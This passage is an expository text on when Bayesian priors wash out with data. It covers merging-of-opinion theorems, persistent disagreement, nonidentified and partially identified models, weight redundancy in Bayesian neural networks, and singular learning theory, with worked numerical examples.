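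A theorem about explanations requires a stronger assumption. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, consider hypotheses written in a formal language that contains arithmetic and some empirical terms. A possible world makes each sentence of the language true or false. The evidence consists of the truth values of a list of sentences, and the theorem assumes that this list separates the worlds, meaning that for any two different worlds, some sentence on the list is true in one and false in the other. Then, with prior probability one, the probability of each sentence in the language goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false as the evidence accumulates. People who give probability zero to the same sentences will also, with probability one, come to agree about all the others.

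Separation plays the same role here as identifiability does in Doob's theorem. No number of machine flips can separate a weighted coin from a biased machine if both hypotheses predict the same flips. Adding an endless series of hand tosses would distinguish them, because the weighted-coin hypothesis predicts a long-run frequency of 70% and the biased-machine hypothesis predicts 50%. So whether Dana and Eli can expect to agree about the coin depends on what kinds of evidence they can get.

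Without separation, a person's belief in a hypothesis H still converges, by the first step of Doob's proof, but the limit is 0 or 1 only if the entire stream determines whether H is true. The philosopher Simon Huttegger calls such a limit a maximally informed opinion. Dana's limit is 0.9 and Eli's is 0.1, and each has then learned everything they can about the coin from the stream. Huttegger proved his 2015 convergence result for a more general kind of updating, in which people can learn from evidence without becoming certain of it. Stewart and Nielsen extend his result to sets of priors in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*.

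### When people are unsure how to read the evidence

Dana and Eli's evidence has no bearing on the question that divides them. Disagreement can also last when the evidence looks highly informative, if people are slightly unsure how it relates to the truth. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) studies two people who want to know whether state A or state B is true. They see the same endless series of signals, each either a or b. In the standard model, each person knows how often a occurs in each state, and the long-run frequency of a, written ρ, reveals the state. In the paper's model, each person instead has a probability density over ρ, which is f_A(ρ) if the state is A and f_B(ρ) if it is B. Both densities are positive everywhere, so every frequency is possible in either state.

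With π_A and π_B as a person's prior probabilities for the two states, the probability she gives to A converges to

1 / [1 + (π_B / π_A) × f_B(ρ) / f_A(ρ)]

Infinite data determine ρ exactly but multiply the prior odds by only a finite factor, f_B(ρ)/f_A(ρ), so the prior odds always affect the posterior odds. In the coin examples, where the prior washed out, the evidence against the wrong hypothesis grew without limit as flips accumulated. Here, the entire infinite series provides the same fixed amount of evidence as a single observation of ρ.

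Acemoglu and colleagues give an example that is easiest to follow with numbers. Two economists, Fay and Gil, read an endless series of studies on whether a policy works. Fay starts with a probability of 1/3 that it does and Gil with 2/3. Fay thinks that 70% of studies reach the right answer, give or take half a percentage point, and Gil thinks that 72% do, with the same margin. Each also allows a 1% chance that the studies are uninformative, in which case any frequency is equally likely whether or not the policy works. The formula then gives these limits for the probability that the policy works:

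| Long-run share of studies favouring the policy | Fay | Gil | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 72% | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.667 |
| 50% | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 30% | 0.000 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 28% | 0.333 | 0.000 | 0.333 |

If 70% of the studies favour the policy, as Fay expected, she becomes nearly certain that it works. Gil expected either 72% or 28%. With infinitely many studies, chance can't explain the difference of two percentage points, so he concludes that the studies are uninformative and returns to his prior. Whatever percentage of the studies favours the policy, their final probabilities that it works differ by at least about 1/3. Before reading any studies, each is about 99% sure of eventually learning the truth and about 99% sure that the other won't.

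Fay and Gil will nevertheless both forecast that 70% of future studies will favour the policy. Their agreement follows from the Blackwell-Dubins theorem, since each density is positive everywhere. But they disagree about whether the policy works, which is what anyone deciding whether to adopt it needs to know.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that it is often sensible to distrust evidence that fits no expected pattern, as Gil does. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country would suggest a secret weapons program, whereas residue at every site tested would suggest a fault in the measurements. They also object that in the standard model, someone who is certain the frequency is either 70% or 30% but sees 55% forever becomes certain of the state that predicts 70% and keeps forecasting 70%.

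The disagreement in this example also appears very slowly. After 1,000 studies, 700 of them favourable, Fay and Gil are both more than 99.9% sure that the policy works, because a sample of that size can't reliably distinguish 70% from 72%. After 100,000 studies with the same share favourable, Gil is back to being 67% sure. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which beliefs grow close and can stay close for a long time before separating. For many real questions, people will run out of data while they still agree.

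Their main theorem is that, for every standard model, there is a way to add uncertainty about the signals, however small, that leaves people disagreeing substantially in the limit. The theorem doesn't show that most small uncertainties have this effect. For a natural family of densities, whether the disagreement persists depends on the tails, meaning how quickly a person's density falls as the frequency moves away from the value she expects.

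Suppose Fay and Gil both start with a 50% probability that the policy works, but Fay expects 70% of studies to be right and Gil expects 90%. If 70% of studies favour the policy, that is 20 points from what Gil expects if it works and 60 points from what he expects if it fails. If his probability density falls with the square of the distance, this result is (20/60)² = 1/9 as likely if the policy fails as if it works, however concentrated the density is. Gil's probability that the policy works settles at 0.9, while Fay's goes to 1. With normal or exponential tails, the ratio goes to zero as the density becomes more concentrated, and the disagreement vanishes. Even with the thicker tails, the gap shrinks to about 0.002 if Gil expects 72% of studies to be right instead of 90%.

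However, thick tails can arise from ordinary assumptions. A normal distribution with uncertain variance can produce the thick-tailed t-distribution, so someone who is unsure how noisy the evidence is may well have a thick-tailed distribution. They use the same data to judge both the hypothesis and how reliable the evidence is.

### The philosophical defence of subjective priors

The convergence theorems are the usual answer to the complaint that subjective priors make science a matter of opinion. Leonard Savage argued in 1954 that people with different priors will approach agreement as they share more evidence. In 1963 Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage called the approximate merging of opinions "one reason why empirical research is called 'objective'". Nielsen and Stewart quote this passage in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* and then dispute it.

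The defence is strongest for claims about future data from a shared stream. Scientific disputes are often about causes or the effects of an intervention, where the defence also requires evidence that separates the hypotheses. Dana and Eli agree on the probabilities for the machine's next flip, but the theorem does not resolve their disagreement about the explanation.

Absolute continuity is a substantial assumption. John Earman, a philosopher of science, suggested in 1992 that shared judgments about which hypotheses get probability zero might help to define a scientific community. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this comes close to begging the question, because a community defined by the condition for agreement will automatically satisfy that condition. They also deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. When there are uncountably many possibilities, every prior must give probability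 zero to some of them, and no general principle determines which ones.

Another objection is that "with probability one" refers, as in Doob's theorem, to the believer's own prior. Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that being certain of converging makes Bayesians immodest. For some questions about an infinite stream, the streams on which an open-minded Bayesian fails to converge form a topologically typical set, yet she must give that set probability zero. Adam Elga replied in 2016 that the argument depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of countably many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Bayesians who reject this rule can consistently doubt that they will converge.

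Elga's reply gives up countable additivity, which the merging theorem needs. Savage's axioms don't include it either, and Pomatto and colleagues show that people can satisfy those axioms, have priors that meet the absolute-continuity condition, and still disagree persistently. Without countable additivity, whole probability functions can also be observationally equivalent, because two of them can agree on every finite sequence of observations but differ on infinite events. If someone's prior is an equal mixture of two such functions, no data will ever shift the weights, so her opinions never merge with either.

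Even with countable additivity, shared evidence can make people disagree more. In an example that Nielsen and Stewart adapt, two people give probabilities of 10% and 90% to some claim G, and both regard a coin as fair and unrelated to G. Both therefore give a probability of 50% to the claim that either G is true and the coin lands heads, or G is false and it lands tails. If they see the coin land heads, this second claim is true exactly when G is, so their probabilities for it become 10% and 90%. Neither has made a mistake, and the disagreement will last unless they get evidence about G.

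Nielsen and Stewart also prove a version of Blackwell-Dubins that doesn't require absolute continuity, provided that every finite body of evidence with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q. They split P into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, with weight δ, and a part concentrated on an event that has probability zero under Q. Under P, the probability of merging with Q is then δ, and the probability of polarization, in which the distance d_n goes to 1, is 1 − δ. Any outcome in between, such as a distance that settles at 0.6, has probability zero under P.

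But the polarization can be invisible in ordinary forecasts. Suppose Eve gives a 50% probability to a coin being exactly fair and otherwise shares Ana's flat prior, so her δ relative to Ana is 1/2. If the coin is fair, Eve will become almost certain that the long-run frequency of heads is exactly 0.5, while Ana will still give that claim a probability of zero. Their disagreement about it approaches the maximum, even though both their probabilities for heads on the next flip approach 50%.

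## What happens to the prior when hypotheses fit every observation equally well?

When hypotheses fit every observation equally well, the prior alone determines their relative probabilities, as it did when Dana and Eli could watch only the machine's flips. The proof is short and also covers a more common situation, in which data settle one part of a question and leave another open.

### The part of the parameter that the data don't reach

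Suppose a full description of some system has two parts. One part, φ, affects the data. The other, λ, makes no difference to the data once φ is fixed, so

P(data | φ, λ) = P(data | φ)

For Dana and Eli, φ is the chance of heads when the machine flips the coin, and λ is whether that chance comes from the coin or from the machine. The prior for the pair is P(φ) × P(λ | φ), so Bayes' rule gives

P(φ, λ | data) = [P(data | φ) × P(φ) / P(data)] × P(λ | φ)

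The bracket is just the posterior of φ. By the definition of conditional probability, the left-hand side also equals P(φ | data) × P(λ | φ, data). Comparing the two expressions gives

P(λ | φ, data) = P(λ | φ)

Given φ, the posterior of λ exactly equals its prior, however many observations there are. Two observationally equivalent hypotheses have the same φ and differ only in λ, so their posterior odds always equal their prior odds.

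Gustafson (2009), in *What are the limits of posterior distributions arising from nonidentified models*, uses this split to work out what would remain uncertain with infinite data. In a well-behaved model, the posterior of φ narrows to the true value φ₀, which is the most that Doob's theorem could guarantee here. The posterior of λ then approaches P(λ | φ₀), the prior for λ conditional on φ₀. This limit may be as wide as the original prior for λ or much narrower, depending on how the prior relates λ to φ. Rügamer (2026), in *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks*, finds that the prior also persists among weight settings that compute the same function.

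### Two fertilizers that always go on together

Suppose a farm always applies two fertilizers together. Their effects on yield are a and b, and each plot gives one observation

y = a + b + noise

where the noise has variance 1. Hal's prior treats a and b as independent, each normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Here φ is a + b, and λ can be a − b.

Hal starts with a variance of 2 for a + b. In a normal model like this one, precisions (one divided by the variance) add up, and each plot contributes a precision of 1. After n plots, the precision is n + 0.5 and the variance of a + b is 1/(n + 0.5). The difference a − b also starts with a variance of 2, but it is independent of a + b under Hal's prior and absent from the likelihood, so its variance stays at 2. Since a is half the sum of a + b and a − b,

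variance of a = ¼ × [1/(n + 0.5) + 2] = 0.5 + 1/(4n + 2)

| Plots | Variance of a + b | Variance of a − b | Variance of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 2 | 0.524 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.500 |

The variance of a falls toward 0.5, not 0, and most of the drop happens in the first ten plots. When Hal measures a, b acts as a source of error. Averaging removes ordinary noise because it differs from plot to plot, but it can't remove b, which is the same on every plot. With infinitely many plots, Hal would therefore learn as much about a as he would from a single measurement with an error variance of 1.

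Ida thinks the first fertilizer could be much stronger, so she uses a prior variance of 9 for a and 1 for b. Suppose the true value of a + b is 3 and both of them see an enormous number of plots. Each splits the total between a and b in proportion to their own prior variances, so Hal estimates a at 1.5 and Ida at 2.7. Their remaining standard deviations for a are about 0.71 and 0.95, respectively.

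Hal and Ida both predict an average yield effect of 3 on any further plot with both fertilizers, and their priors no longer affect that prediction. Their priors still matter if the farm runs out of the second fertilizer and uses only the first. Hal then predicts an average effect of 1.5 and Ida predicts 2.7, and no record of past plots can show whose prediction is closer.

Data can also settle a question only partly. If effects are proportional to dose, a plot with u units of the first fertilizer and v of the second has an average effect of ua + vb. With unlimited data from the usual plots, Hal's remaining variance for that average effect is (u − v)²/2. It is zero whenever the doses are equal, including doubled doses, which the farm has never tried. For 1.1 units of the first and 1 of the second it is only 0.005, and for 10 units of the first and 1 of the second it is 40.5. So the data can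 settle a question about a plot unlike any observed, if the answer depends only on φ.

### Indirect learning

The plots did teach Hal something about a, although a is not identifiable. His estimate moved from 0 to 1.5 and his variance halved. Statisticians call this indirect learning. The posterior of λ is an average of P(λ | φ) over the posterior of φ:

P(λ | data) = average of P(λ | φ) over P(φ | data)

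If λ and φ are independent under the prior, P(λ | φ) is the same for every φ, so the data don't change beliefs about λ. Hal's beliefs about a − b are an example. If λ and φ are correlated, as a and a + b are, beliefs about λ change when beliefs about φ do. But the data affect beliefs about λ only through φ, and the prior alone determines how a change in beliefs about φ changes beliefs about λ.

The prior can make indirect learning look arbitrarily precise. Suppose a and b each still have mean 0 and variance 1, but their prior correlation is r instead of zero. With unlimited data, the posterior variance of a approaches (1 − r)/2.

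| Prior correlation of a and b | Limiting variance of a | Limiting standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

People with these four priors all see the same plots, make the same forecasts for further plots and estimate a at 1.5, but they differ widely in how sure they are of that estimate. If only the first fertilizer has an effect, with a = 3 and b = 0, the person whose prior has a correlation of 0.9 has an estimate that is wrong by nearly seven of her own standard deviations. More plots of the same kind will never reveal her mistake.

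Indirect learning can be complete even without such an extreme prior. Suppose each of infinitely many farms has its own soil quality, and under the prior these qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean γ. Yields depend on γ only through the soil qualities. The average of infinitely many soil qualities is γ with probability one, so data that determine all the qualities also determine γ. Florens and Simoni prove results of this kind for more elaborate models with infinitely many parameters. They stress that the learning depends on the conditional prior of the identified quantities given the unidentified one, which in this example is the assumption that soil qualities scatter around γ. That assumption has to be correct, but no prior knowledge of γ itself is needed.

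### Does a prior make a parameter identifiable?

With a correlation of 1, the person was certain from the start that a = b, so she could find both by halving the total. Florens and Simoni use almost the same model to distinguish several meanings of "identified". A prior confined to the line a = b makes the model identified in a Bayesian sense, because each parameter value the prior allows gives a different distribution of data. Florens and Simoni call this kind of identification "completely artificial" in models with finitely many parameters.

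*How likelihood and identification went Bayesian* records a long debate among statisticians, who at first disagreed about whether the term "identification" involved the prior, the likelihood or the posterior.

Joseph Kadane argued in 1974 that identification is a property of the likelihood, so it is the same for Bayesians and non-Bayesians. Philip Dawid later defined λ as nonidentifiable when P(λ | φ, data) = P(λ | φ), the equation derived above. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) report that this amounts to a lack of identifiability in the likelihood. Kadane's usage is more useful for judging whether data can wash out a prior, because if the prior alone settles the question, the data have not washed it out.

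Identification depends on the likelihood, so researchers have to examine the likelihood to check for it, and counting parameters is not enough. Gustafson describes a study that applies two imperfect diagnostic tests to people from three populations. The model has nine unknowns, made up of the three disease rates and six numbers for how the tests behave in people with and without the disease. The data also supply nine independent proportions, three from each population, but Timothy Hanson and Wesley Johnson proved in 2005 that the model isn't identified. If researchers assume that the tests err independently of each other, two populations with different disease rates are enough for identification. However, two tests with similar chemistry may well go wrong on the same people.

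Dennis Lindley remarked in 1971 that nonidentification causes Bayesians no real difficulty. In one sense this is true, because a prior whose probabilities add up to 1 always yields a posterior whose probabilities do too. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, accepts this but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because some quantities will have identical priors and posteriors. He also warns about improper priors, whose total probability is infinite. If Hal had used flat priors over all possible values of a and b, the plots would give him a sensible posterior for a + b, but his probability for a − b would still be spread evenly over the whole number line, and he would have no posterior for a. San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, considers the role of identification in Bayesian statistics still open to debate and critically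 examines a recent defence of Lindley's position.

A posterior can look reasonable even when the data cannot distinguish between the hypotheses. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, considers a probability with a Beta(2,2) prior and data that carry no information about it. The posterior is also Beta(2,2), with a mean of 0.5 and a 95% interval from about 0.09 to 0.91. A reader who saw only these figures could mistake them for the result of a small experiment. Comparing the posterior with the prior reveals the problem here, but it would not in Hal's case, where indirect learning changed his beliefs about a.

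A reasonable prior also does not necessarily favour the true hypothesis when several fit the data equally well. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) studies networks in which each input x has its own unseen random disturbance z. In the simplest case, the output depends only on W(x + z), where W is a weight. For any nonzero constant C, replacing W with W/C and each z with (C − 1)x + Cz leaves W(x + z) unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well.

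Under the prior, small disturbances are more probable than large ones. Suppose the true disturbances average zero and are independent of x, and that x² averages 4 and z² averages 1. With C = 0.8, the substitute disturbances have a mean square of 0.2² × 4 + 0.8² × 1 = 0.8, so they are more probable under the prior than the true ones. Each observation adds another disturbance, which raises the false version's log probability density by about 0.1 relative to the true version's. After a thousand observations, the false version's density is about e^100 times the true version's, apart from a fixed factor for the prior on W. Yacoby and colleagues prove that, for any bounded prior on W, false versions of this kind eventually become more probable than the true one if x has a larger mean square than z. In this example the false weight is 25% too large, which leads to poor predictions on new inputs.

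The theorem concerns the single most probable combination of weight and disturbances. In a linear version of the example, averaging over all possible disturbances would recover W. But many practical methods search for one good combination, and the prior's advantage can then grow with the data instead of staying fixed.

### Partial identification

Data can also confine a quantity to a range without locating it inside. Suppose a survey approaches 10,000 people to find out how common a disease is. Of these, 80% respond, and half of the respondents have the disease. If λ is the share of non-respondents who have it, then

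prevalence = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × λ = 0.4 + 0.2λ

Since λ is between 0 and 1, the prevalence is between 40% and 60%. Statisticians call this range the identified set and say that the prevalence is partially identified. Contacting ten times as many people would locate the ends of the range more precisely, but it would not narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same.

*On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) derives the limit of the posterior in problems like this. The data locate the identified region, and the prior determines the posterior distribution within it. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* gives the corresponding rates for models in which the data impose only inequalities on a parameter. The posterior density falls exponentially fast outside the identified region, but if the region has an interior, the density there stays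 above a positive constant.

People who update correctly on the same infinite survey can still disagree about the prevalence. With a flat prior on λ, every prevalence from 40% to 60% remains equally probable. Someone who expects sick people to avoid surveys, and so gives λ a Beta(20,5) prior, gets a mean of 56% and a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Someone who assumes that non-respondents are like respondents gets exactly 50%.

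In large samples, Bayesian and frequentist intervals are almost the same if the problem meets the conditions of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that they differ under partial identification. Asymptotically, a Bayesian highest-density set leaves out part of the estimated identified set, whereas a frequentist confidence set extends beyond the ends of the estimated identified set.

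In the survey, a Bayesian with a flat prior on λ gets a central 95% interval of about 40.5% to 59.5%, which leaves out the 5% of her probability that lies at the two ends. A frequentist who wants to cover the whole identified set with at least 95% confidence gets about 39% to 61%, because he has to allow for sampling error at each end. The Bayesian's guarantee holds on average over her prior, not for every value of λ as the frequentist's must. If no non-respondent has the disease, so that the prevalence is 40%, a large enough survey will almost certainly give her an interval that excludes the true value.

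Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, finds that the data can affect the shape of a Bayesian posterior inside the identified set. If the prior fixed that shape in advance, the Bayesian answer would add little to the frequentist one. His example is a drug trial in which some people always take the drug, some never take it, and the rest follow their assignment. No amount of data reveals how the first group would have done without the drug, or the second group with it. With flat priors on these two unknowns, each contributes a uniform uncertainty to the drug's average effect, with a width equal to the corresponding group's share of the population.

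If 60% of people comply, the identified set for the average effect is 0.4 wide, however the other 40% divide between the two groups. But the division affects the shape of the posterior, because the sum of two uniform uncertainties has a nearly flat density when one is much wider than the other, and a nearly triangular one when they are about equal. The trial reveals the size of each group, so it changes the posterior's shape as well as the ends of the interval.

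The benefit was small in Gustafson's simulations. Using all the data instead of just the ends of the interval typically raised the posterior density at the true value by 2.4%, and in another example, on the interaction of genes and environment, the gain was negligible. Using the prior properly within the interval helped more. In the drug trial, the density at the true value was typically about 15% higher than when he cut the original prior off at the ends of the interval. But he drew the true values from the same prior that the analysis used. As he acknowledges, the comparison therefore measures how useful a prior is when performance is averaged over that prior. It doesn't show that using the prior this way would help someone whose prior is wrong.

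An analysis can instead avoid favoring any value within the identified set. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) puts a posterior on the set itself. For the survey, that posterior would describe only the uncertainty about the set's two ends. The method can also check the model's assumptions, because a high posterior probability that the set is empty suggests that no parameter value satisfies them given the data. Toru Kitagawa proposed in 2012 to report the range of posterior probabilities that a class of priors produces, which separates conclusions supported by the data from those that depend on the prior. If the class includes every prior on λ, the probability that the prevalence exceeds 35% is close to 1 under all of them, while the probability that it exceeds 50% can be anything from 0 to 1.

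### Near-ties

Many rival hypotheses agree on almost every observation and differ on a few. The average log-likelihood ratio per observation is then small but positive, and the data will eventually favour the true hypothesis. The number of observations needed to reach even odds is roughly

n ≈ log(prior odds against the truth) / (average log-likelihood ratio per observation)

Suppose that the prior odds are a million to one against the truth, and that the hypotheses give different probabilities to only one observation in a thousand on average. If each of these observations favours the truth by 10 to 1, six of them bring the odds to even, which takes about 6,000 observations on average. The number needed can vary considerably because the informative observations are so rare. There is about a 45% chance that 6,000 observations will include fewer than six informative ones, but only about a 2%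 chance that 12,000 will.

| Frequency of telling cases | Observations needed at 10⁶ to one against | Observations needed at 10¹² to one against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 60 | 120 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 million | 12 million |
| None | No number is enough | No number is enough |

If observations that distinguish the hypotheses become a thousand times rarer, the data needed grows a thousandfold, whereas squaring the prior odds against the truth only doubles it. The objection that data will wash out the prior therefore assumes that such observations are common, or at least that they occur at all. If they occur once in a billion observations, a dataset of a million has a 99.9% chance of containing none. The posterior odds will then equal the prior odds, as they would if the hypotheses fit every possible observation equally well.

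The farm can separate the effects of the two fertilizers by leaving the second one off some plots. One such plot measures a with an error variance of 1, so Hal learns as much about a from it as he would from infinitely many plots with both fertilizers. Once he knows a + b, the variance of a after m such plots is 1/(m + 2), so 98 of them bring it down to 0.01. If only one plot in a thousand gets the first fertilizer alone, he needs about 98,000 plots in total, and if none does, the variance never falls below 0.5.

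## Do neural networks meet the conditions of the theorems?

Neural networks don't meet the conditions of the Bernstein-von Mises theorem if the hypotheses are weight settings, because many different settings compute the same function. If the hypotheses are functions instead, a network's predictions can converge as data accumulate, even though its weights stay uncertain forever. But theorems about functions define convergence as agreement on the inputs that occur in training, and two networks can agree on all of those and still differ elsewhere.

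### Many weights, one function

A small example network has one input, x, and three hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an input weight, replaces the product with zero if it is negative (called ReLU), and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network's output is the sum of the three neurons' outputs. Each pair in the table gives a neuron's input weight and output weight.

| Setting | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Sum of squared weights |
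|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 2) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 10 |
| Swapped | (−1, 1) | (2, 2) | (0, 0) | 10 |
| Rescaled | (4, 1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | 19 |
| Split | (√2, √2) | (−1, 1) | (√2, √2) | 10 |

All four settings compute the same function: 4x for positive x and −x for negative x. Swapping the neurons changes only the order in which their contributions are added. Rescaling leaves the function unchanged because doubling a neuron's input weight doubles its contribution, and halving its output weight undoes this. The split setting divides the first neuron's contribution equally between that neuron and the spare one.

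Swapping neurons produces separate copies of a solution. Five different neurons can be ordered in 120 ways, and forty in about 8 × 10⁴⁷. Rescaling and splitting can be done by any amount, so they produce continuous curves of weight settings that all give the same output and therefore the same likelihood.

The effect on the Fisher information is easiest to see in the model y = abx + noise. If the noise has variance 1 and x² averages 1, the Fisher information is the matrix

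I(a, b) = [ b²  ab ; ab  a² ]

whose determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0 for every a and b. The Bernstein-von Mises theorem needs this matrix to have an inverse, which it never does, and more data of the same kind only multiply it by a larger number.

In practice, weight uncertainty can even grow with the data. In *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict properties of molecules and computed an approximate posterior for the output layer's weights. When they increased the training set from 1% to 20% of the available examples, the average standard deviation of those weights rose from 0.05 to 0.11, while the uncertainty of the predictions fell. The variance of a prediction is roughly the sum of zᵢ²σᵢ², where zᵢ is a feature computed by the earlier layers and σᵢ is the standard deviation of its output weight. This sum can fall while the average σᵢ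 rises if the large features are paired with the more certain weights, and training had moved the features toward that pattern. However, the approximation treats the weights as independent of each other, and the features changed with the size of the training set, so the result is only weak evidence of how an exact posterior would behave.

### Rügamer's limiting posterior

Rügamer works out the limiting posterior for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Every weight has the same zero-centred normal prior, which amounts to penalizing the sum of squared weights in training. A network with M* hidden neurons generates the data, and the model has M hidden neurons.

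If M = M*, there are no surplus neurons. Among rescaled versions of a neuron, the prior favours balanced ones, such as (2, 2) over (4, 1). Rügamer concludes that with infinite data the posterior shrinks to M! equally probable points, one for each ordering of the neurons. Those points are the most probable settings, but the conclusion seems too strong for the whole posterior if the prior stays fixed. The weights (2.2, 1.82) compute almost exactly the same function as (2, 2), and with a prior variance of 1 their prior density is 93% as high. Data can't change the relative probability of settings that compute the same function, so some spread across the rescaled versions has to remain. It would disappear if the penalty on large weights grew as data accumulated. In his simulations the variance within a single ordering did fall to about zero, so any remaining spread must have been small.

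If M > M*, a group of neurons can together compute the same function as one true neuron. A neuron that contributes a share c of the output has both of the true neuron's weights multiplied by √c, and the shares in the group add up to 1. The split setting in the table has shares of 0.5 and 0.5, but 0.9 and 0.1 would give the same function and the same sum of squares. The likelihood and the prior density are therefore the same for every split, so the distribution of the shares depends on how much of weight space lies near each one.

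With p inputs, the shares in a group follow a Dirichlet distribution with parameter (p + 1)/2 for each neuron. The Dirichlet distribution extends the Beta distribution to several shares. Rügamer takes this result from *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), which he co-wrote. For example, if there are five inputs and two neurons share the work of one, each share has a Beta(3,3) distribution, with a mean of 0.5 and a 95% probability of lying between about 0.15 and 0.85. If the function is already known, this range is the same after a thousand observations as after a trillion. The prior density is constant along the splits here, and a prior of a different form could give a different distribution.

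In a wider network, each neuron has a smaller share, so any single weight looks less uncertain. But there are more shares to determine, and Rügamer describes the uncertainty as redistributed rather than eliminated.

He tested the theory on data from a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons, plus noise with standard deviation 1. The models had 5, 10, 20 or 40 hidden neurons, and the training sets ranged from 64 to 16,384 examples. He sampled from the posterior with Markov chains, which move through weight space in small random steps, and started each chain from a trained network.

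As the training set grew, width soon made almost no difference to prediction error. With 64 examples, the root-mean-square error on test data was 0.220 for the models with 5 neurons and 0.299 for those with 40. With 2,048 examples, the errors were 0.203 and 0.204. In the 5-neuron models, the total variance of the weights stayed constant as the training set grew, because the different orderings of the neurons remained equally good. In the wider models, the shares closely followed the predicted Beta distributions for groups of 2 to 14 neurons.

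Each chain was expected to switch between orderings less than once, so a single chain greatly understates how uncertain the weights are. The chains moved freely among the splits, though. In a related experiment with 40 neurons, uncertainty about the weights stayed nearly constant from 64 to 16,384 examples, while uncertainty about the function fell below a preset threshold in the fifth round of data collection.

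Redundancy can also distort the results of methods that work directly with weights. One such method helps a network learn a second task without forgetting the first by discouraging changes to weights that were important for the first. In a network with 20 neurons, when five would have been enough, redundancy inflated the importance estimates about sevenfold. Correcting for this reduced the error on the second task by about 0.125.

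These are small networks with a known true function. Neurons can also be swapped and split in deeper networks, but those networks have additional redundancies that Rügamer's theory doesn't describe.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the Bernstein-von Mises description for models whose Fisher information has no inverse at some weight settings. Its central quantity is the free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together give to the data:

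F_n = −log ∫ P(data | w) × φ(w) dw

Here w is a weight setting and φ is the prior density. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) gives Watanabe's expansion for large n:

F_n = n × L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

L_n(w₀) is the average negative log-likelihood per observation at an optimal setting w₀. The number λ is the learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity.

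In a regular model with d parameters, λ = d/2 and m = 1, so each parameter adds ½ log n. This is because the posterior concentrates in a ball with a radius of order 1/√n. The prior probability of that ball is of order n^(−d/2), and its negative logarithm is (d/2) log n (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*).

If many settings are optimal, there is no single ball, so Watanabe's theory looks at the volume of all the good settings. Let K(w) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model at w from the truth. The prior probability of the settings with K(w) ≤ ε then behaves, for small ε, like

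c × ε^λ × [log(1/ε)]^(m − 1)

for some constant c. This is how the theory defines λ and m. Levine's version assumes that the model contains the true distribution, that K is real-analytic (a strong form of smoothness) and that the prior is smooth and positive. The sharp corner in a ReLU means that the smoothness assumption can't be taken for granted.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) interprets λ as a weighted count of the directions in weight space that the data constrain. A direction counts ½ if the loss rises with the square of the distance, ¼ if it rises with the fourth power, and 0 if the loss doesn't change. For the coin whose chance of heads is 0.5 + t³, K is proportional to t⁶ near t = 0, so the same pattern gives a λ of 1/6.

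### A worked example

Take y = abx + noise again, with noise of variance 1 and x² averaging 1, and suppose the true function is zero. Then

K(a, b) = a²b²/2

This is zero whenever a = 0 or b = 0, so the optimal settings form a cross. Let the prior be uniform over the square where a and b are both between −1 and 1. The condition K ≤ ε means that |ab| ≤ δ, with δ = √(2ε), and the prior probability of this is

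δ × [1 + log(1/δ)]

For small ε, the expression is proportional to √ε × log(1/ε), so λ = ½ and m = 2. The logarithm comes from the crossing, where the strips around the two lines widen and merge.

A regular model for comparison is y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise, where the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the true function is zero. Its K is (a² + b²)/2, the good settings form a disc, and λ = 1 with m = 1. After n observations, the data can barely distinguish settings with K below 1/n from the truth. The table gives the share of the prior on these settings.

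| Observations | y = abx + noise | y = ax₁ + bx₂ + noise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42% | 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 7.4% | 0.016% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.1% | 0.00016% |

At a million observations, the complexity terms of the free energy are about 6.9 − 2.6 = 4.3 for the singular model and 13.8 for the regular one. The singular model also predicts better on average. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) derives that the expected divergence of a Bayesian's predictions from the truth equals the increase in expected free energy from one more observation, minus the part no model could avoid. Since λ log(n + 1) − λ log n is about λ/n, the expected divergence is roughly 1/(2n) for the singular model and 1/n for the regular one.

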